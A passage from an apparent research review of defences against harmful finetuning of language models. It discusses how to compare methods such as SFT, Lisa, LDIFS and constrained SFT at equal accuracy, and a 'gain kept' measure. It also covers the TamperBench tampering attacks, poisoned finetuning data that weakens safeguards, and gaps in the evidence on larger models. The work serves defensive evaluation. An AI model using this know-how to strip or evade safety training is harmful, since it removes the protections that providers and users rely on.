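SFT at a rate slightly below medium would probably be safer than the defence at the high rate and just as accurate. The defence lowers the harmful score by 18 points at the high rate and accuracy by only 3, but a straight line between the low and medium SFT runs passes through a harmful score of 19 at 67% accuracy. If the defence had scored 10 at 67%, it would have been safer than SFT at the same accuracy.

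Researchers would also need to plot a curve for the defence, since a single setting may not show it at its best. In a fair test, they would give every method the same number of trials, choose settings on different prompts from those used for the final scores, repeat the chosen runs, and then compare the methods at equal accuracy. In the *Antidote* experiments on GSM8K, Lisa was somewhat safer than SFT in this kind of comparison, and LDIFS was less safe than SFT.

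Kim and colleagues plotted such curves for SFT, with MT-Bench in place of accuracy, but reported weight averaging at only a few settings. *TamperBench* runs 40 trials for each attack on each model and keeps the most harmful resulting model whose general ability fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search can select a model that has lost much of its general ability, as when full finetuning reduced Qwen3-8B's score on a knowledge test from 59% to 18%.

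A provider can also use a curve to choose its default settings, but it loses the protection of those defaults if it lets customers set their own learning rate.

### Tasks with little left to learn

A defence can't lose much accuracy on a task that the model could already do. In Wang and colleagues' SST-2 test of Qwen2.5-7B, constrained SFT was only 3.6 points less accurate than SFT. But SFT itself had raised accuracy by only 8.7 points, so the customer lost two-fifths of the gain from finetuning. With A₀ for accuracy before finetuning, a more informative measure is the share of the gain that the defence keeps:

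$$\text{gain kept}=\frac{A_{\text{defence}}-A_0}{A_{\text{SFT}}-A_0}$$

Here the measure is 5.1 / 8.7, or 59%. It is useful only when SFT produces a substantial gain, so it is meaningless in Li and colleagues' SST-2 runs, where SFT apparently learned nothing.

General tests such as MMLU and MT-Bench have the same weakness to a greater degree. A defence that prevented all learning would keep the original model's scores on both, so these tests can show damage to general ability but not whether the model learned the customer's task.

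### Starting models that already comply

Many experiments start from a model with weak safeguards, partly for a practical reason. Huang and colleagues explain in their survey that they safety-train a raw Llama2-7B themselves because they want to track its loss on the safety data, which they can't get for a ready-made chat model. Some public chat models also start out weak. Mistral-7B-Instruct scores 0.64 for harmfulness in *TamperBench* before any tampering, and the worst attack raises this only to 0.90.

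A defence has less damage to prevent when the model is already weakly aligned before finetuning. In the *Antidote* experiments on SST-2, poisoned data raised SFT's harmful score by about 27 points, so an error of 4 points is 15% of the rise. For a model whose score rose from 2 to 79, the same error would be only 5% of the rise.

When a model starts with weak safeguards, it is also harder to tell whether a defence preserves them or adds new ones. A method that trains on safety data can lower the harmful score below its starting value, as Surgery probably did, even if it does little to reduce the effect of harmful examples. Researchers can separate the two by reporting each method's harmful score before finetuning, after finetuning on clean data and after finetuning on poisoned data.

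### Newer models and commercial use

Researchers have repeated on newer models many of the experiments first run on 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but mostly on 2024 models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Results on models from 2025 or later are scarcer. Those described so far include runs of Lisa and SaLoRA on Qwen3-4B and tests of constrained SFT on Gemma-3-4B. Entesari and Fazlyab also found that poisoned data still weakens Qwen-3.5-4B, a 2026 model, under SFT. The only test of LDIFS on a newer language model is Kaczér and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B.

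Model size is a bigger gap in the evidence, since the largest model in any of these defence comparisons has 14 billion parameters. *TamperBench* attacked models of 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to tamper with as 8-billion-parameter ones, but those runs included no defences. It is therefore unknown whether a penalty strength or learning rate chosen on a small model would suit a much larger one.

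In their public descriptions of their safety checks, Microsoft and OpenAI don't mention limiting drift during training, so it is unclear whether either does.
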